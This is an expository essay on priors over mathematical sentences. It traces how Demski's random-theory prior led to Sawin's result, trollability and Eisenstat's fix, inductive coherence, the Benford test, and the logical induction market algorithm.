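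These replies are reasonable if the aim is to learn about the world, with arithmetic as a tool. Gaifman and Marc Snir took a similar view in 1982, when they fixed the truths of arithmetic at probability 1 and required only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves the sentences of arithmetic out of the definition, although arithmetic was added in order to have probabilities for more complex sentences. A standard that already contains the answers to open mathematical questions is of little help to someone who wants probabilities for them.

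Demski had hoped it would be enough to make a weaker demand, that all true Π1 sentences reach probability 1. A Π1 sentence states that a checkable property holds for all x. The consistency of any axiom system that a program can list is a Π1 sentence, so the reasoner would eventually accept the consistency of every such system that is consistent. But at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin proved that if a prior is coherent over arithmetic, approximable, and gives probability 1 to all true Π1 sentences, it gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence. A Π2 sentence states that for all x there is a y such that a checkable property holds.

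At least one true Π2 sentence must have probability 0. If a Π2 sentence ("for all x there is a y") is false, some particular x has no suitable y. That fact is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1, and the false Π2 sentence has probability 0. If every true Π2 sentence had a positive probability, a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when the program's estimates for it eventually stay above some positive number. This would turn every "for all x there is a y" question into a "there is an x such that for all y" question, and a classical theorem rules out any such general translation.

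The abstract in MIRI's *New report*, which announced Sawin and Demski's write-up, refers to "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 sentences. Demski's 2013 summary gives the limiting probability as 0, which agrees with the argument above.

P_L avoids this error because it does not meet the Π1 demand. Even after conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic, it gives every true sentence of arithmetic a positive probability, but it leaves some true generalizations below 1. That seems the better tradeoff, since later evidence can still raise a probability of 0.8 but can never raise a probability of 0. At the workshop, Marcello Herreshoff suggested drawing only Π1 sentences as a different compromise. True Π1 sentences would then reach probability 1, but the resulting theories would leave some more complicated sentences undecided, so the probabilities of a sentence and its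 negation could add up to less than 1.

### Proofs

A new proof cannot change P_L, which already gives every theorem probability 1. Proofs do matter for computable priors. A computable prior cannot be coherent over arithmetic, but it can obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and update on each theorem as someone proves it. One might hope that its probabilities would converge as proofs accumulate.

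*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that they need not, a result due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. "Trolling" here means manipulating someone's beliefs by choosing which true theorems to prove to them. The result applies to any computable prior that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives every theorem a positive probability, and to any sentence x whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

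Some theorem y must then have P(y given x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every refutable sentence, being the negation of a theorem, would have one below 1/2. A program could compare each sentence's conditional probability with 1/2 and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program that always gives an answer can do this, even if it may answer as it likes for sentences that are neither. (This assumes that the program computes probabilities as exact fractions. If it can only approximate them to any desired accuracy, the same argument gives a bound as close to 1/2 as one likes.)

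Since y is a theorem, so is "x implies y". This sentence is true in every case where x is false, but only in a fraction P(y given x) of the cases where x is true. Updating on it multiplies the odds of x, P(x)/P(not-x), by that fraction, which is at most 1/2. The updated prior meets the same conditions, so one can repeat the step with another theorem. Ten updates take odds of 1:1 to 1:1024 or lower. Applying the method to not-x raises the odds of x instead. If x is undecidable, someone could drive its probability up and down forever using only true statements.

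The Banach–Tarski theorem states that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reduce someone's belief in the axiom, because it reveals a consequence they had not considered. But a computable prior always leaves some consequences of x and of not-x unrecognized, and an adversary can choose to reveal only the consequences of one of them.

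A reader of the post pointed out that a theorem prover could limit the swings by following each "x implies y" with a matching theorem about not-x. But the main problem the post raises is that a reasoner might mislead itself through the order in which it looks for proofs. The post also reports a suggestion that the problem comes from ignoring where the information comes from. For example, someone shown a few balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions about the colors if another person chose the balls for their color rather than at random.

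Sam Eisenstat's 2018 construction, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, uses a prior that also models the source of the theorems. It draws sentences from G as Demski's process does, but rejects a sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are enough to show that it contradicts the earlier ones. A program can always check this with a truth table. Eisenstat treats the resulting sequence as the order in which a theorem prover announces its results. When the prover announces S, the reasoner updates on "S is the next sentence in the sequence", whereas Garrabrant's argument assumes an update on S alone.

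That argument no longer works, because "x implies y" is true whenever x is false, but it is not always the next announcement when x is false. Until the announcements settle a sentence φ, the next draw could be φ, with a chance of at least G(φ), or not-φ, with a chance of at least G(not-φ). The probability of φ therefore stays between G(φ) and 1 − G(not-φ), whatever the prover has announced. If G(φ) and G(not-φ) are both 0.001, no selection of proofs can push the probability of φ below 0.001 or above 0.999 without settling φ.

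The probabilities also converge. Some finite set of sentences includes φ and has nearly all of G's probability, so the process is almost certain to draw φ before anything outside the set. The probability that it accepts φ therefore depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values for the set are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, and announcements can only rule them out, so the possible combinations eventually stop changing, and after that the probability of φ barely moves. A large enough set makes the remaining movement as small as one likes. The limit depends on which sentences the prover eventually announces, but not on their order. If these include all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent over Peano arithmetic.

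Unlike P_L, Eisenstat's prior can be computed to any desired accuracy. It also gives B probability 1 given A and "A implies B", as does any prior that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Mercier and colleagues proposed requiring this property in 2026 as a possible middle way between full coherence and ignorance of logic.

However, Christiano's objection applies in full to this construction, because updating on an announcement has the same effect as restarting the process with the announced sentences already in the theory. The commenter had accused Hahn of confusing this restarting procedure with conditioning. If the prover announces "exactly one of a, b, c is true", and G is much more likely to draw a or not-a than anything else that bears on the three, then a gets a probability of about 1/2, and b and c get about 1/4 each.

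*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that the prior also leaves no room for uncertainty about long combinations of "and", "or" and "not", even though checking them can take more computing time than anyone has. The post proposes enforcing only those checks that finish within a set time. A later update reports that such a check can accept a series of sentences and then reject both φ and not-φ. The process drops any check that does this and continues under looser ones, so the reasoner may become nearly certain that a check still in force will eventually be dropped.

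## From random sentences to random programs and to logical induction

The estimates of P_L converge to coherent probabilities, but convergence doesn't constrain the estimate at any particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that an approximation can give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. This matters most for statements about long computations. The obvious proof of such a statement is a record of the whole computation, so the estimate might become reasonable only after someone has run the program and no longer needs an estimate.

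Suppose a program prints a single number. Until it finishes running, an approximation could give probability 1 both to "the program prints 0" and to "the program prints 1", even though they obviously can't both be true.

Other proposals from the same period had this weakness too. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) groups Demski's paper with two MIRI reports, Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) and Soares and Fallenstein's *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* (2015). All three study sequences of probability assignments that satisfy more and more of the probability axioms as computing time grows, which guarantees little about beliefs at any finite time.

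### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant developed a variant, the modified Demski prior, that draws random programs. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps or rejects the list as a whole:

1. Start with the axioms of a base theory, such as Peano arithmetic.
2. Feed random bits to a universal computer and read its output as a list of sentences.
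3. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, add all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

P\*(φ) is the probability that φ ends up in the theory. If a k-bit program prints only φ, it is drawn first with probability 2^−k, so P\*(φ) is at least 2^−k whenever φ is consistent with the base theory. These one-sentence programs also ensure that the process eventually settles every sentence, so P\* is coherent for the same reason as P_L.

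Drawing a program T differs from drawing the sentence "everything that program T prints is true", which the original process could already do if its language could express it. Garrabrant's reason is that different things can contradict the sentence and the program. Suppose T prints only theorems, forever. The original process might first draw "T prints at least one false sentence". This can be consistent, for the same reason that a consistent theory can contain every instance of a generalization and also the generalization's negation. If the process keeps that sentence, it must reject "everything T prints is true". In the modified process, only a conflict with particular sentences that T prints can exclude T. Theorems conflict with no consistent theory, so the process accepts T whenever it draws T.

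T's theorems have probability 1 under either prior, so the difference shows only in the approximations. Once an approximation to P\* has drawn and kept T, it accepts the sentences T prints later, long before it could find their proofs.

### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant and colleagues turned this behavior into a general condition. Let p_n(φ) be an approximation's estimate for φ at stage n. A sequence of sentences φ(1), φ(2), … is quickly computable if one program prints them in order and reaches φ(n) in a time polynomial in n. An approximation is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

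- **Contradiction:** the estimate for a contradiction approaches 0.
- **Convergence:** p_n(φ(n)) converges whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each φ(n) provably implies φ(n+1).
- **Exactly one:** p_n(φ(n)) + p_n(ψ(n)) + p_n(χ(n)) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, the base theory proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true, even if it doesn't prove which one.

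These conditions pair the nth sentence with the nth stage, even if its shortest proof is far too long to find by then. For example, suppose a program f always returns 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows enormously and there is no general proof that it always returns one of these values. The sentence "f(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write for each n, and running f would prove it. Putting this sentence in one place of the exactly-one condition and contradictions in the other two shows that its estimate at stage n must approach 1 as n grows. The estimates must therefore reflect the pattern long before anyone could run f(n).

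The convergence condition is needed for infinite lists of mutually exclusive sentences φ(n), such as "the program prints n". Let ψ(n) be the sentence that one of the first n is true. Each ψ(n) implies the next, so p_n(ψ(n)) approaches some limit q. The estimate p_n(ψ(n−1)) has the same limit, because a sequence that alternates between ψ(n) and ψ(n−1) also meets the condition. The estimate for not-ψ(n) approaches 1 − q. Exactly one of ψ(n−1), φ(n) and not-ψ(n) is true, so p_n(φ(n)) must approach 1 − q − (1 − q) = 0.

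A sequence may also repeat the same sentence forever. For such sequences, the conditions imply that the estimates converge to a coherent assignment. The conditions don't limit the time needed to calculate p_n, which may be exponential or worse.

### The 2016 algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the following approximation to P\* is inductively coherent. At stage n, it works like this:

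1. Start a list with the first n axioms of the base theory.
2. Draw 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, and run the universal computer on each string for 2^n steps.
3. Go through the outputs in order, adding all the sentences of an output if a checker accepts the enlarged list, and none of them otherwise.

The estimate p_n(φ) is the exact probability that φ ends up on the list. A program can calculate it by trying every combination of strings, but there are 2^(4^n) combinations at stage n. At stage 5 that is 2^1024, or more than 10^308.

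The checker rejects a list if some proof of length at most 2^n derives a contradiction from it. Its closure rule, which prevents stuck runs, also rejects a list if the checker would reject it both with φ added and with not-φ added. Every consistent list passes this test, and any list that passes can be extended with φ or not-φ without being rejected.

The rule makes the estimates for φ(n) and not-φ(n) add up to nearly 1. A program that prints only φ(n) needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n, so each draw has at least a c/n² chance of producing one, for some constant c > 0. The same is true of not-φ(n). With 2^n draws, both are almost certain to come up, and the checker accepts exactly one of them.

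Suppose that a program w of k bits quickly lists the theorems φ(1), φ(2), and so on. Each draw begins with w with probability 2^−k, so w almost certainly comes up within the first N draws, for some fixed N. Only finitely many programs precede it. Any contradiction among their outputs, or between them and the base theory, has a finite proof, and the checker finds all these proofs once n is large enough. The sentences kept so far are then consistent with the base theory and therefore with all of w's theorems. The checker never rejects a consistent list, so it accepts w's output. Since 2^n outgrows every polynomial, that output includes φ(n) for large n. The probability of φ(n) therefore approaches 1, and the algorithm never needs a proof of φ(n).

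The exactly-one condition follows when w lists the sentences "exactly one of φ(n), ψ(n) and χ(n) is true". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which uses the older name "uniform coherence", credits the original proof mainly to Fallenstein. The proof doesn't carry over to P_L, because an early draw there may have ruled out "everything w prints is true". This doesn't show that every approximation to P_L lacks the property.

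### Digits of pi and the Benford test

Inductive coherence doesn't ensure that "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" gets a probability of about 10% before anyone can compute the digit. The exactly-one condition extends to ten alternatives, so the probabilities of the ten possible values of the 10^nth digit must sum to nearly 1 as n grows. But assigning 0.91 to one value and 0.01 to each of the others meets this condition, just as assigning 0.1 to each does. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect the 10% answer.

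The Benford test is about this kind of guess. Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for the digit 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The test applies the law to a sequence that starts with 3^3 = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. An algorithm passes the test if, within a set time limit, its probabilities for "the first digit is 1" approach log₁₀ 2 along the sequence. The test relies on two conjectures, that the first digits in this sequence also follow the law and that they contain no pattern that would allow a better quick guess.

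Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that passes without having the number built in. To estimate a sentence's probability, it searches for a short program that picks out a set of sentences including this one, called a reference class. Its estimate is the fraction of true sentences among the members of the class it has time to settle. It also checks whether another program can pick out part of the class with a clearly different fraction, since that part might be a better guide. For a part with m settled members, the allowed deviation is proportional to the length of the program that picks it out and to √(log log m / m), which is roughly the deviation coin tosses would produce.

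The algorithm gives each sentence a single probability instead of a series of improving estimates, and its designers did not try to make it satisfy the probability axioms in the limit, which they called its main drawback. After a more general version of the frequency result, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that there were separate solutions for respecting logical relationships and for learning frequencies, but that the methods for one did not seem to help with the other.

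### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both properties from a single condition. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, traders can buy or sell shares in φ at the price p_n(φ), and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover outputs its results. By day n, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

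A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the announcements so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

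For example, suppose that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one a day. If the announcement comes on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, every share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover outputs "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. Prices that avoid exploitation must therefore be consistent with the logical relationships between undecidable sentences too.

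The same reasoning applies to quickly listed theorems. If p_n(φ(n)) fell below 0.95 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 5 cents, and repeat. So p_n(φ(n)) must approach 1. If the axioms prove that exactly one of several sentences is true, a similar argument shows that the sum of their prices must approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that logical induction implies inductive coherence and is much stronger.

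Another theorem relates probabilities to frequencies. Suppose each sentence in a quickly computable sequence is provable or refutable, and the fraction that are true is p, both overall and on every infinite subsequence that a trader-like rule could select. Then p_n(φ(n)) approaches p. For example, if the digits of pi at certain very late positions are unpredictable in this sense, the probability of "this digit is a 7" approaches 1/10 along the sequence, although the probability for each individual digit eventually moves to 0 or 1. Under the corresponding assumption, the probabilities of the Benford sentences approach log₁₀ 2.

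Christiano's 90% example is different because the reasoner learns the overall frequency without seeing any individual cases. Suppose that, for each quickly listed batch of sentences, the axioms prove that exactly 90% are true. Another theorem implies that the average price in the batch then approaches 0.9, though individual sentences can have different prices.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

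The prices and the trades depend on each other, which can lead to a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". If a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at any other price, there is no price at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares traded to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another then does neither at some price in between.

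The algorithm's market maker sets each day's prices against a single trader. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would stay unchanged if the market maker raised the price of every sentence the trader wants to buy and lowered the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping prices between 0 and 1. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit whatever turns out to be true. The market maker searches for rational-number prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and so less than $1 over all days.

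The algorithm deals with every trader at once by combining them all into one. For each trader k and each whole-dollar budget b, it makes a copy of the trader, scales down the copy's trades so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars, and gives the copy weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted losses of all the copies add up to at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the combination. But the market maker keeps the combination's total gain below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

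### Comparison with P_L

The prices of a logical inductor converge to a coherent assignment p_∞ that, like P_L, gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with the axioms. The lower bound on the probability of such a sentence φ is G(φ) for P_L and C × 2^−k for p_∞, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a fixed constant. If a program can list infinitely many sentences that are jointly consistent with the axioms, p_∞ also gives positive probability to all of them being true at once.

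On bit sequences, p_∞ multiplicatively dominates the universal prior M, but M does not dominate p_∞. Demski expected P_LS to dominate only exponentially, but over M′2, which is more powerful than M.

Both assignments violate the Gaifman condition and give some true generalizations a probability below 1. For example, the probability that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns to the consistency of Peano arithmetic stays below 1 in the limit. But for any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to the bounded statement "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows.

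A logical inductor's main advantage over P_L is in how its estimates behave before they converge, and even these guarantees are asymptotic. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to 0. The theorems restrict the prices on all but finitely many days, without specifying which days are the exceptions.

No computable function of φ and ε can bound how long the price of each provable sentence φ takes to rise above 1 − ε and stay there. With such a bound, a program could decide whether φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price was still below 1 − ε after the time given by the bound. If φ is provable, the program finds a proof. If not, the limiting price is below 1, so the program eventually finds a price that is too low after the bound. The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by brute-force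 search and tests each candidate against every combination of truth values for the traded sentences. A user also cannot direct it to work on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and present them as a theoretical model.

### What the later work took from Demski

The 2012 paper's influence is clearest in *Inductive Coherence*, which Demski co-wrote and whose algorithm is explicitly a modification of the 2012 one. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues say they use Demski's framework for assigning probabilities to sentences, and acknowledge that Demski's algorithm was already coherent in the limit. They also credit the 2012 paper as the first they know of to formally state the requirement that every consistent theory a program can list should have positive probability.

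In an abridged draft from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues also named Demski, along with Ian Hacking and Christiano, among those who had proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. The full paper makes the same point but cites only Hacking and Christiano.

The market in logical induction involves no random theories. Garrabrant and colleagues trace its main ideas to Solomonoff, to earlier work on learning through prediction markets, and to Dutch book arguments, which test beliefs by whether a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from them. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* links logical induction's confidence in programs that list theorems to the modified prior, because that prior gives infinite lists positive probability. But the proof in *Logical Induction* relies on a trader that buys underpriced theorems. There is good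 evidence that logical induction took its formulation of the problem and at least one of its requirements from Demski, but not that it took its mechanism from the random-theory priors.

### Random programs and Bayesian updating

In February 2018, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tried to add random programs to Eisenstat's prior. That prior is computable because its process almost certainly draws φ or not-φ by a known time. Programs that print lists would remove this guarantee, since nobody can tell in advance whether a program will eventually print φ.

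The proposal therefore uses programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each program reads the series of sentences so far and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the length of the series. One program might enforce the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Another might encode trust in a program T by rejecting any series that contains both "T prints φ" and not-φ.

The process gathers these checks at random. When φ comes up, it drops any check that runs out of time or rejects both φ and not-φ. If the remaining checks disagree, it chooses between φ and not-φ with probabilities proportional to the total weight of the checks on each side, then drops the checks on the losing side. Tossing a fair coin instead would leave the reasoner wrong on half of these questions forever. As the reasoner updates on true theorems, checks that reject any of them drop out and the rest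 keep their weight. The post argues informally that the reasoner would come to trust the correct checks.

The obstacle, as described earlier, is that the reasoner may become nearly certain that a check still in force will eventually lapse. The post considers letting the process stop when a check rejects both φ and not-φ, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. A later edit says that a program could still compute the result to any desired accuracy in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and that a proof will follow.

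The guarantee that makes the prior computable is also a problem when the reasoner has to predict which sentences it will observe. The reasoner may have good reason to expect that neither φ nor not-φ will appear for an astronomically long time, but the process will almost certainly produce one of them by a known date.
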